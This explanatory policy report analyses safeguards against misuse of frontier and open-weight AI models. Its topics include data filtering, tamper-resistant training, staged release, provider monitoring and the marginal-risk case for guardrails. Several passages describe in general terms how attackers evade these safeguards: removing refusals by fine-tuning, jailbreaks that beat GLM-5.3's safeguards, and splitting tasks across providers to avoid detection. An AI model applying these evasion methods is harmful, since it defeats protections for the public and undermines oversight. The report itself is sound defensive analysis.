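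The Forum's slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, distinguish incident reporting, a formal notice sent to a government authority after the event, from information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report. A company that feared this might hesitate to send a competitor an early and uncertain warning.

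Even if the six members had cooperated perfectly, they would have missed much of the activity seen in the autumn. The attacker in the South Korean bank case used models from DeepSeek, Z.AI and xAI, none of which was on Meserole's list. The Forum plans to try sharing information with AI companies outside its membership. Chinese developers may be hard to include, because the Forum's members accuse some of those developers of copying their models.

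### Customers whose data nobody keeps

Pooling is even harder when a business customer's agreement bars the provider from keeping prompts or answers, because the provider then has nothing to compare with another company's records.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that, under Private Safety Processing, text from customers without data retention stays on infrastructure they control. OpenAI sees only an alert's category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the text, for example to appeal a ban. By late November, OpenAI was telling GPT-6 Cyber customers without data retention to check that they had set up the system.

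Anthropic's planned system will send its alerts to the customer, whose staff will review them. This is useful if a thief has stolen an employee's password, but much less useful if the customer is the attacker. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models for internal work with no retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, although the filters still check each request as it arrives.

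Both designs make it harder to pool evidence, because a company that can't read a conversation can't tell a competitor what the customer was trying to build.

### Hosts and suppliers of computing power

Companies that host open-weight models could monitor their customers as closed providers do, but the model's developer usually can't make them. For example, a host doesn't need Z.AI's approval to offer GLM-5.3.

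Anthropic has more influence over the cloud companies that offer Claude, because they need its permission. Customers of Google's Agent Platform must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model before they can use Claude with reduced cyber safeguards. On Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic restricted the programme to customers with a data-retention exemption, because as of October Bedrock did not yet support human review of automated safety flags. Large hosts can evidently pass on monitoring data when a contract requires it, but even one of the biggest lacked part of the necessary system.

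There is less evidence about what hosts do with open-weight models, but it suggests that their checks are easy to pass. Epoch AI used a hosting company to run GLM-5.3 and got the model to build working attacks on Firefox. The host's checks did not prevent this, though it might have treated a stranger differently from a known research group. In the South Korean case, the attacker apparently reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller, so a duty to check customers would have to cover resellers too. It would also have to apply in many countries, because a customer can move the same model to a host with looser rules.

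Companies that rent out machines see less than those that host models. They know who is paying, which machines the customer uses and for how long, but they don't normally inspect what runs on them. They could verify customers' identities and act on complaints from victims, but they could hardly recognise misuse from the size of an order. GLM-5.3's compressed weights fit on one server with eight 80-gigabyte processors, which many ordinary businesses rent. A rule aimed at the huge computing power used to train frontier models would not cover such a rental.

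People who run a model on their own hardware avoid all of this, because no other company receives their requests. Hosts therefore have the most influence over people who want the largest models and can't afford the hardware to run them. That influence will shrink as smaller models improve.

### Stopping the harm outside the model

Some controls apply to the physical or digital step that causes the harm, so it doesn't matter which model the person used.

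Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. These checks work the same way whether the customer got advice from Claude, a private copy of Kimi K3 or a textbook. But a supplier that doesn't screen orders weakens the protection offered by those that do, much as an unprotected model weakens other companies' guardrails. Each supplier also sees only its own orders, just as each AI company sees only its own part of a task split among several companies. Comparing sequences with known threats is also less effective when a new sequence doesn't resemble any of them.

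In computer security, the equivalent is to repair the flaw. Once an organisation installs the repair, no attacker can use that flaw against it. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders should focus on such repairs because dangerous abilities will spread anyway. He lists ordinary weaknesses such as exposed administrator pages, out-of-date software and accounts protected only by a password. The NCSC's later statement on AI-assisted attacks had the same emphasis. Saxe also argued that AI had not yet caused a crisis, but he wrote that on 1 July, before the autumn attacks.

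AI companies are paying for some of this work. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for organisations such as water utilities and community banks, and wants them to use it within about six months. Anthropic is giving $35 million in credits to groups that secure open-source software. Much of this support is the companies' own services, so it doesn't directly pay for replacing old equipment or hiring staff to install repairs.

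Finding flaws is now easier than repairing them and getting the repairs to users. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws that could give an attacker greater control of a machine, all in the core of one popular operating system. Somebody has to confirm and repair each flaw, and then every user has to install the repair. Publishing a repair before users receive it can help attackers, as Epoch AI showed when it turned Mozilla's published fixes into working attacks on Firefox.

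### When part of the task runs on a local model

If someone gets part A of a task from one closed provider and part B from another, then does part C on their own machine, the two providers cannot see part C, however well they cooperate.

| Measure | What it can still stop or detect | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Part A or B | The part requires approval, and the local model can't do it |
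| Sharing between providers | The link between A and B | The companies have a reason to compare the accounts |
| Monitoring by hosts | Nothing | It would see part C only if the person used a host |
| DNA screening and software repair | The attempt to cause harm | The person needs ordered DNA or an unrepaired flaw |

In this example, providers that share what they see would still miss Part C. That part is likely to be the most openly harmful, since the closed models would have refused it, so it would best explain the other two.

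Identity checks can still stop the whole task if A or B is too hard for any model the person can run. For a given task, that protection lasts only until open-weight models catch up. In cybersecurity, vetted defenders can use the time to find and repair flaws with the closed model, and those repairs last after attackers get an equally good model. Biology has no equally quick repair, so the extra time helps less there unless governments and companies use it to improve screening.

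## What can be done before a model's weights are published?

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the most durable protection a developer can give an open-weight model. In experiments with small models, this worked well for biology, although the models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it. Developers can also test how dangerous an attacker could make a model, and delay or withhold the weights if the results are worrying. Few developers have published such tests, and the law rarely requires them to withhold weights.

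### Leaving knowledge out

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to train away the model's general tendency to refuse. If filtering the training data kept the model from learning anything about a pathogen, the attacker would have to find the missing material, judge whether it was correct, and train the model on enough of it.

The main test of filtering dangerous material out of training data is *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues published in August 2025. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on an ordinary collection of documents and others on the same collection with material related to biological threats filtered out. One version of the filter searched for suspicious terms and passed the documents it caught to a classifier, which decided what to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the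 computing power needed to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on text about biological threats, as an attacker might. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps, or rounds of adjustments to the weights, using 300 million tokens of text, roughly the length of 2,500 books. Other methods of protection failed after less than a tenth as much training. The researchers detected no loss of ability on unrelated tasks from filtering.

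The protection mostly failed when the researchers gave a filtered model a textbook or scientific paper that contained the answer to a question about biological threats. Filtering removes facts but leaves the model able to read and reason, so connecting it to a search engine may restore much of what it lacks. The user or the model still has to find the right documents. Human experts do this better than novices, and Casper and colleagues think models that know a field may also do it better than models that don't, though they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

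It is also uncertain how well the result applies to frontier models. GLM-5.3 has more than 100 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment. Larger models often learn more from each document, so they might pick up dangerous knowledge from the few that a filter misses. A form of filtering that OpenAI tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. Outsiders can't easily tell why the results differ, because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering.

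Filtering training data seems to work best when a developer can remove a whole field of science. It has been less durable for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as offensive language. Computer security is harder still, because a model that had learned nothing about software flaws would be bad at repairing them. A filter that is too broad also removes useful documents, and the developer may discover only after a long training run that a filter failed.

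Even so, filtering has wide support among researchers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls it the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Developers could also train selected abilities into a separate part of the model and leave that part out of the published version. They could then keep the full model for vetted users, but Tse and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated this approach only at small scale.

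### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers have to filter training data before the most expensive stage of training. For models that already have dangerous knowledge, researchers have tried two other methods. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a protection survive attempts to train it away, for example by simulating those attempts and adjusting the weights until the protection holds.

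Papers that introduce these methods often report that the protections survive training on thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. The results were much worse when other researchers ran the attacks.

| Protection | Hostile training it withstood | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training and unlearning | Dozens of steps at most | Various researchers |
| Best tamper-resistant methods | Several hundred steps | Researchers other than the inventors |
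| Filtered training data, in *Deep Ignorance* | Up to 10,000 steps | The researchers who built the filter |

These figures come from different models and attacks, so they give only a rough ranking. The last figure also deserves some caution, because outside tests have tended to find less tamper resistance than was first claimed.

Unlearning often fails because it tends to hide knowledge instead of erasing it, so a little further training can bring it back. More durable methods usually damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which gives developers a commercial reason not to use them.

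A large number of training steps may not be much of an obstacle, since Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The cost would be far higher for a model the size of Kimi K3, but only one person has to pay it. Finding suitable training material may be harder than paying for the computing, though nobody yet knows how much that would slow an attacker down.

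Some researchers have tried to teach models false information about dangerous procedures, so that any answers they gave would be useless. So far, these models don't reliably repeat the false information across different questions, and the training can interfere with their knowledge of other subjects.

Some unlearning methods helped with the main weakness of *Deep Ignorance* by stopping a model from using dangerous documents that a user gave it, but the protection lasted only until someone tampered with the model. No known method reliably protects a model against an attacker who can both retrain it and supply documents.

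### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot provides a rare commercial example of a developer deliberately weakening a model before publishing it. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the release wouldn't extend what freely available models can do. Constantin reports the results of Moonshot's own unpublished test, which measures how often a model can exploit real software flaws:

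| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about five-sixths of its improvement over Kimi K3. The cuts also moved it from just above to just below DeepSeek's model, which people could already download.

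Moonshot's filtering differed from that in *Deep Ignorance*. Because Kimi K3.1 Pro shares its base with Kimi K3, Moonshot's cuts probably changed what the model practised at the end of training but left intact what the base had already learned about software and security. If so, someone with the weights could restore the missing skill by giving the model more practice. They would need suitable tasks and enough computing power to train such a large model, which a well-funded group could obtain but most people could not.

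AISI later found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks, but this doesn't show whether the cuts worked as Moonshot intended. AISI's comparison didn't include a version trained without the cuts, and it didn't cover exploit development. An independent test would need to measure how well the versions with and without the cuts exploit software flaws, followed by another test after someone had tried to train the skill back in.

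### Testing for the worst case

A developer has to attack its own model before release to learn what an attacker could get from it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and published the results in August 2025 as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared them with closed models and other open-weight models.

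The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that was then one of OpenAI's strongest. Even o3 fell below the level that OpenAI's safety policy classes as high risk in either field. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

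According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a biology test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, two other open-weight models, performed about as well as gpt-oss-120b. So gpt-oss added little mainly because other developers had already published models that were almost as good.

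OpenAI's comparison with other open-weight models is an example of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it. For a single test, a simple version is:

added ability = score of the altered model − score of the best model already available

Taking DeepSeek V4.1-Flash as the best available model, Moonshot's figures imply that Kimi K3.1 Pro would have scored 4.8 points above it without the cuts. With them, it scored 4.7 points below, which suggests that the release added nothing. But each model may solve tasks that the other fails. If their failures were unrelated, someone who tried both would solve about 97% of the tasks, compared with 85.7% using DeepSeek's model alone. Both models probably fail on many of the same hard tasks, so the real gain would be smaller.

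Marginal comparisons can also hide a gradual increase. If each of five releases scores four points higher than the best model before it, each increase looks minor, but the total is 20 points. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

Few similar studies have followed OpenAI's. Casper and colleagues (2026) knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives detailed scores for programming and hacking but no results from hostile fine-tuning.

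These tests are also hard to do well. A protection that survives one kind of tampering may fail against another, and small changes to the training can alter the result. OpenAI has more skill and computing power than most attackers, which makes its estimate more cautious. But attackers can later use tools that didn't exist when the developer ran its test.

A test can show that a model is dangerous but can't prove that it is safe, as the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026. That month Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A company with a closed model can respond to such doubt by monitoring the model's use more closely, but a company about to publish weights has to decide whether to go ahead while the doubt remains.

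### Z.AI's two-week delay

Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights from 14 to 28 August 2026 while it tested the model and gave security partners early access.

The *GLM-5.3* model card says that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected", but some of the improvement was deliberate. Axios reports that Z.AI trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model improved most at building attacks, where its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. All the gains came from training after the base model was finished, so Z.AI could have left out some of that practice, as Moonshot later did.

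Z.AI said it had added protections including systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Baptista and Chen report that critics say these are harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model. Only the training is part of the weights, and it seems to have been weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the published model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, and its comparison includes Claude's filters.

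The two-week delay was more useful as a head start for defenders. Z.AI said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects. Two weeks is very little time to repair that many flaws. Anthropic's partners had several months with Claude Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

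Z.AI also attached licence conditions to the weights, but they are unlikely to affect attackers. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *GLM-5.3* that the licence is not MIT, contrary to an early report. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) describes a separate GLM-5.3 licence that allows commercial use and modification. It requires a security review only for organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. This covers the largest cloud companies but not small hosts, resellers or people running the model themselves.

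### Steps between closed and open

A developer can release a model in stages and watch for problems before giving up control. The developer learns something about how people use the model at each stage, but the protection each stage provides ends once the weights are public.

| Stage | What the developer can still do | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Access for vetted testers | Choose the users and control the setting | Few people look for problems |
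| Public access through an API | Monitor use, add filters and ban users | Attackers may wait for the weights |
| Downloads for approved users | Check who receives a copy | One recipient can pass it on |
| Unrestricted download | Study public copies and warn others | Nobody can recall the model |

Researchers have also looked for ways to let people run part of a model without giving them all of it. In a split deployment, some of the model runs on the user's machine and the rest stays on the developer's server. The two parts have to communicate for every token the model produces, which slows generation, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the hidden part. Developers could also lock a model to approved hardware, but that requires specialised machines that many users don't have.

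A third approach is to publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, while GLM-5.3 has more than 700 billion. None of these approaches is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model independently. Users would therefore lose some of the privacy and independence that make open weights attractive.

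### Deciding when to hold the weights back

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 proposes that developers choose between these options by considering four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do once altered, and how well society can withstand the harm. Under the last criterion, a model could be too dangerous to publish today but acceptable later, after defenders have repaired more software or DNA suppliers have improved their screening.

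Tse and colleagues argue that the limit on dangerous ability should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. A closed provider can tolerate a more capable model because its filters and account checks absorb some of the risk. An open-weight developer has to assume that someone will remove the protections and share the result. The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

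| Zone | Judgement | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered versions | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protections | Release in stages or restrict access |
| Red | The model crosses a limit for a severe harm | Suspend or postpone the release |

The framework also sets how much scrutiny a release needs. A model that exceeds the closed frontier should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that matches the frontier needs standardised tests, and one well below it needs only lighter checks. Developers should test again whenever they change the model's training, tools or release method.

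The hardest decisions are in the yellow zone. Most of the protections that make a yellow-zone model tolerable, such as monitoring and identity checks, stop working when the developer publishes the weights. A staged release can delay the decision and provide better evidence for it, but the model must eventually qualify as green or stay restricted. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. They also say developers should treat worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning as necessary, but Z.AI reports none in its model card. The framework came out three months after GLM-5.3's weights, so Z.AI's next release will be a better test of whether the company follows it.

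The framework doesn't specify how much lower the limit should be, and it recommends an overall judgement rather than separate tests of the four considerations. This flexibility makes sense when the evidence is poor, but it lets a developer under commercial pressure reach the conclusion it wants. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, British and American official bodies have recognised restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards, but there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

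### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct rules, and has placed duties on the providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A provider that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

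These duties apply to both open and closed models. The Act doesn't prohibit publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk, and it doesn't explicitly require providers to test against hostile fine-tuning. The EU's Code of Practice explains in more detail how providers can comply, but signing it is voluntary.

Tse and colleagues explain that the Act also places a provider's duties on people who alter a model, if their changes significantly affect its generality, abilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines suggest, as a rule of thumb, that changes do this when they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who does it would usually stay below the threshold.

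In the United States, no federal law requires a developer to test a model before publishing its weights. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to disclose how they manage severe risks. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its most demanding duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Because it is mainly a transparency law, a developer can comply with it and still publish a dangerous model.

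China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They can affect how Z.AI or Moonshot runs a chatbot there, but not how someone in another country uses the downloaded weights. In guidance on open models, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and specify prohibited uses. The guidance is voluntary, so developers can publish weights without following it.

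National rules reach only some developers. The EU can put pressure on a foreign company that wants European customers, since the AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market. It has much less power over a developer with no staff, assets or sales there. Thresholds based on training computation also exclude smaller models, which are the easiest to run privately.

A country can also order download sites and hosting companies to remove a model, but only those within its borders.

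## Are frontier guardrails worth having if unprotected models exist?

Guardrails on a frontier model are worth having while they are hard to bypass and no downloadable model can do the same job. For any one ability, that period usually lasts months. How much that time helps depends on whether defenders can use it, which is easier in computer security than in biology.

### The case that guardrails are pointless

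The argument has three premises:

1. An attacker whom one model refuses can switch to a model that won't.
2. That model is good enough for what the attacker wants to do.
3. Guardrails get in the way of honest users.

If all three are true, guardrails have drawbacks and prevent nothing. Uren comes close to this conclusion. He calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors an "unwinnable battle", and wants governments to prepare for a world where everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk.

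Attackers can switch models, as one did after a model refused to help him attack Telegram applications, but many don't. The hacker who broke into at least 14 companies stayed with two closed models for more than 1,000 sessions. Saxe expects attackers to avoid relying on closed models because dedicated teams monitor and block them there. That is probably true of careful attackers, and it partly supports having guardrails, because driving those attackers away from the best models helps whenever the alternatives are worse.

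Whether unprotected models are worse than frontier models depends on the task. DeepSeek's cheap models were good enough to test hundreds of organisations for well-known weaknesses. But in July 2026, Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at exploiting known flaws, so someone who needed that skill would have been much worse off using it. Each new open-weight release increases the number of tasks for which people lose nothing by switching.

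Guardrails burden honest users, and in computer security this can also create risk, because refusing to help a defender may leave a flaw unrepaired. Saxe warns in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that heavier guardrails, including passing security questions to weaker models, make it harder for startups and independent researchers to build better defences. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the current restrictions excessive and probably counterproductive for security in the long run. These are good reasons to make guardrails more precise, but they justify removing guardrails only if the burden does more harm than the guardrails prevent.

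### Working out what guardrails prevent

Marginal risk, the risk that a model adds, depends on the baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain that the baseline can be what people can do unaided, the models available in an earlier year, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. They consider marginal risk easier to measure than total risk because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their absolute probability well.

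Suppose an attacker succeeds 2% of the time without AI, 5% of the time with an unprotected model and 12% of the time with a frontier model that has no guardrails. The unguarded frontier model adds ten percentage points compared with no AI. But if a guarded frontier model refuses, the attacker can still use the unprotected one, so guardrails that always hold lower the success rate by only seven points, from 12% to 5%. In 1,000 attempts, they would prevent 70 successful attacks. The unprotected model would still add 30 successful attacks compared with no AI, and guardrails on closed models can't prevent those.

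Real guardrails prevent less than seven points, because some attackers get past them. If an attacker who gets past receives the frontier model's full help and everyone else falls back on the unprotected model, then:

points prevented = 7 × (1 − share of attackers who get past)

| Situation | Attacker's success rate | Points prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails always hold | 5% | 7 |
| 30% of attackers get past them | 7.1% | 4.9 |
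| Attackers get partial help by splitting the task, which takes them to 9% | 9% | 3 |
| A downloadable model is as good as the frontier model | 12% | 0 |

More attackers get through guardrails if they keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working, about 65% of attackers will get through within ten attempts, and the guardrails then prevent only 2.4 points. Leaks on this scale are plausible for some harms. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that in the pilot run of a benchmark from the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, almost a third of AI models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity. But this is a share of responses, so it doesn't show how many attackers would get what they needed.

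The same calculation can include the burden on defenders. Suppose refusals slow down repairs enough to raise every attacker's success rate by one point. Guardrails that always hold would still lower the overall success rate by six points. Once a downloadable model had caught up, the same guardrails would raise it by one point. A provider should therefore be more willing to relax a guardrail on a security task once open-weight models can do that task well, especially if many defenders need help with it.

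Relaxing one guardrail is different from abandoning them all, because guardrails can keep preventing harm for as long as closed models stay ahead of unprotected ones. By the time a downloadable model takes attackers to 12%, the newest closed models might take them to 20%, and guardrails on those models would prevent that eight-point increase. Guardrails limit most attackers to roughly what the best unprotected model can do, but that limit rises as more capable open-weight models are released.

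### What a delay is worth

The guardrails' total effect also depends on how long the lead lasts:

attacks prevented = attempts per month × months of lag × gap in success rate × share of attackers stopped

With 100 attempts a month, a six-month lag and guardrails that always hold, the seven-point gap means 42 fewer successful attacks. A four-month lag would mean 28 fewer, and an eight-month lag 56 fewer. If 30% of attackers get past the guardrails, the six-month figure falls to about 29. These figures assume that the gap stays at seven points and then closes all at once. If it narrows steadily, guardrails that always hold prevent about half as many attacks.

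This calculation assumes that attackers don't wait. A patient attacker can wait six months, download the new model and succeed 12% of the time, so the guardrails only delay the attack. But if defenders use those months to repair enough flaws to halve the success rate, the patient attacker succeeds only 6% of the time, and the delay has prevented half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

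AISI makes this argument by treating the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period when AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require model developers, hosting companies and users to secure the systems they control during that time. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this view because it sells defensive tools, but AISI has no such interest.

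Claude Mythos Preview gives an idea of how long the window is. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to selected defenders. Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. The number of flaws that Anthropic's partners had found by then matters less than the number that had been fixed on users' computers.

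Attackers can develop an attack faster than a repair reaches users. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, but GLM-5.3 turned one of Mozilla's published repairs into an attack in as little as 12 hours. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. Their work also shows how defenders can use an open-weight model. Their attacks on the latest versions of Firefox also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which they reported to Mozilla and which Mozilla repaired in the update of 27 October.

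A delay is worth little if guardrails also keep defenders from using the better model. Trusted access is meant to solve this, but defenders who face long reviews or continued refusals lose some of the few months that the delay gives them.

### The moving baseline

Comparing a model with what is already available is the right way to work out what its guardrails prevent. The comparison becomes dangerous when every company uses it to decide how careful to be, because each company's decision changes what the next company compares its own model with.

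Suppose the best unprotected model gives attackers a 6% success rate. Three companies have closed models that would raise it to 7%, 8% and 9% without guardrails. The company with the 7% model removes its guardrails because that adds only one point. The company with the 8% model then removes its own because that adds only one point to the new rate, and the company with the 9% model does the same. Attackers now succeed 9% of the time instead of 6%, although no company thinks it added more than one point. If all three had kept effective guardrails, the rate would have stayed at 6%.

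A baseline from a fixed date would show the full increase in risk, which developers need to see whether the total has become too high. But they also need the comparison with current models to judge their own guardrails, because guardrails that no longer prevent anything would still look effective against the fixed baseline.

Williams and colleagues call the gradual version of this problem a "boiling frog" effect, and warn that standards could also fall suddenly if one careless release led several companies to lower their safeguards at once. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport rules compare new systems with existing ones, but they require new systems to be at least as safe.

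As of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models in some way. Williams and colleagues quote the terms:

| Company | Version | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | May lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of its thresholds without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May "adjust accordingly" if another developer's highly capable model lacks comparable safeguards |
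| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust security levels for a model not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security" |
| Meta | February 2025 | Sets its limits by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a harmful scenario |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to existing tools, including "currently available open-weights models" |
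| Amazon | February 2025 | Considers whether a model gives "material 'uplift'" beyond public research and existing tools |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say openly that they may relax protections. The other three define a dangerous model partly by comparison with existing ones, so a model can stay under the limit simply because similar models exist. The Frontier Model Forum also uses this kind of comparison to decide which risks belong in a framework. Its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says frameworks are especially valuable when a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

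Some of these terms have changed or soon will. Anthropic has since issued version 3.0 of its policy, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges it to reverse that version's retreat from the company's commitments to pause. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the company's existing framework to class Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber ability. But OpenAI was already rewriting that framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

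OpenAI's existing clause on responding to rivals' weaker safeguards has the clearest limits. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model with "High" ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the rival's. These limits prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it could still lower its standards as that company lowers its own.

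Companies may also misjudge their rivals, because they don't know all of a competitor's safeguards and even their own models are hard to measure. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it added stricter protections without being sure the model had crossed the threshold for them. A company that overestimates a rival's model, or underestimates its safeguards, may remove guardrails that were still preventing harm. Two models with similar scores may also be good at different things, so removing the guardrails from both can help an attacker who uses them together.

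### Did the warnings about open models come true?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks people exaggerated the danger of a downloadable Mythos. He had taken the risk seriously in April 2026, when Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* described the weakness of computer systems as far more tangible than the biological risks people had raised about GPT-4. But in early October, more than a month after Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April, attacks would have increased but the world would have been more or less fine.

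Within weeks, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people began to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but partly revised it. He was nervous about his position and noted that he isn't a security expert. He conceded that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people make software, and he gave more credit to those who had soberly predicted a period of instability. He still thought some warnings went too far, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in criminal hands.

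Lambert is right that finding a flaw is only one step in causing harm. The Firefox attack, for example, works only if people visit the attacker's website. But GLM-5.3's quiet first month is weak evidence about what a leak of Mythos in April would have done. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders had been finding flaws with Mythos for months. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before any of that work. The quiet month Lambert observed is also what one would expect if the restrictions on Mythos helped.

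The lack of damage may also have been luck. In *AI #192*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues that friendly testers carried out most of the important hacks up to late October, and that this won't last. The ARTEX attacks, which became public that autumn, did harm people, but they don't settle the dispute. They relied mainly on cheaper models and known weaknesses, so they resemble the increase in attacks that Lambert expected more than the disaster he doubted.

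Even if Lambert is right, guardrails are not pointless. In the worked example, seven more successes per hundred attempts would mean more ordinary attacks rather than a disaster, but preventing those attacks would still spare people harm.

### Wide access with monitoring

Saxe wants companies to make their strongest cyber abilities widely available in closed models, while monitoring for abuse and responding quickly. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. He also thinks defenders have more to gain, because a skilled and well-funded team can already break into almost any organisation and AI adds little to what such a team can do.

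That last point doesn't apply to unskilled attackers, such as the hacker with 14 victims, and they may gain the most. Having more defenders than attackers also helps only if the defenders act. A software company can scan its code before release, but it can't make a small hospital install the fix.

Saxe's proposal removes restrictions but keeps guardrails such as monitoring and bans, which interfere less with honest users than refusals do. These work only if the provider can recognise abuse, and Uren points out that in security work this depends on knowing the user's intent. Wide access with monitoring therefore suits tasks that many defenders need to do and that downloadable models can nearly do. It is riskier for abilities that only the newest closed models have, because the provider may discover the misuse only after the attack.

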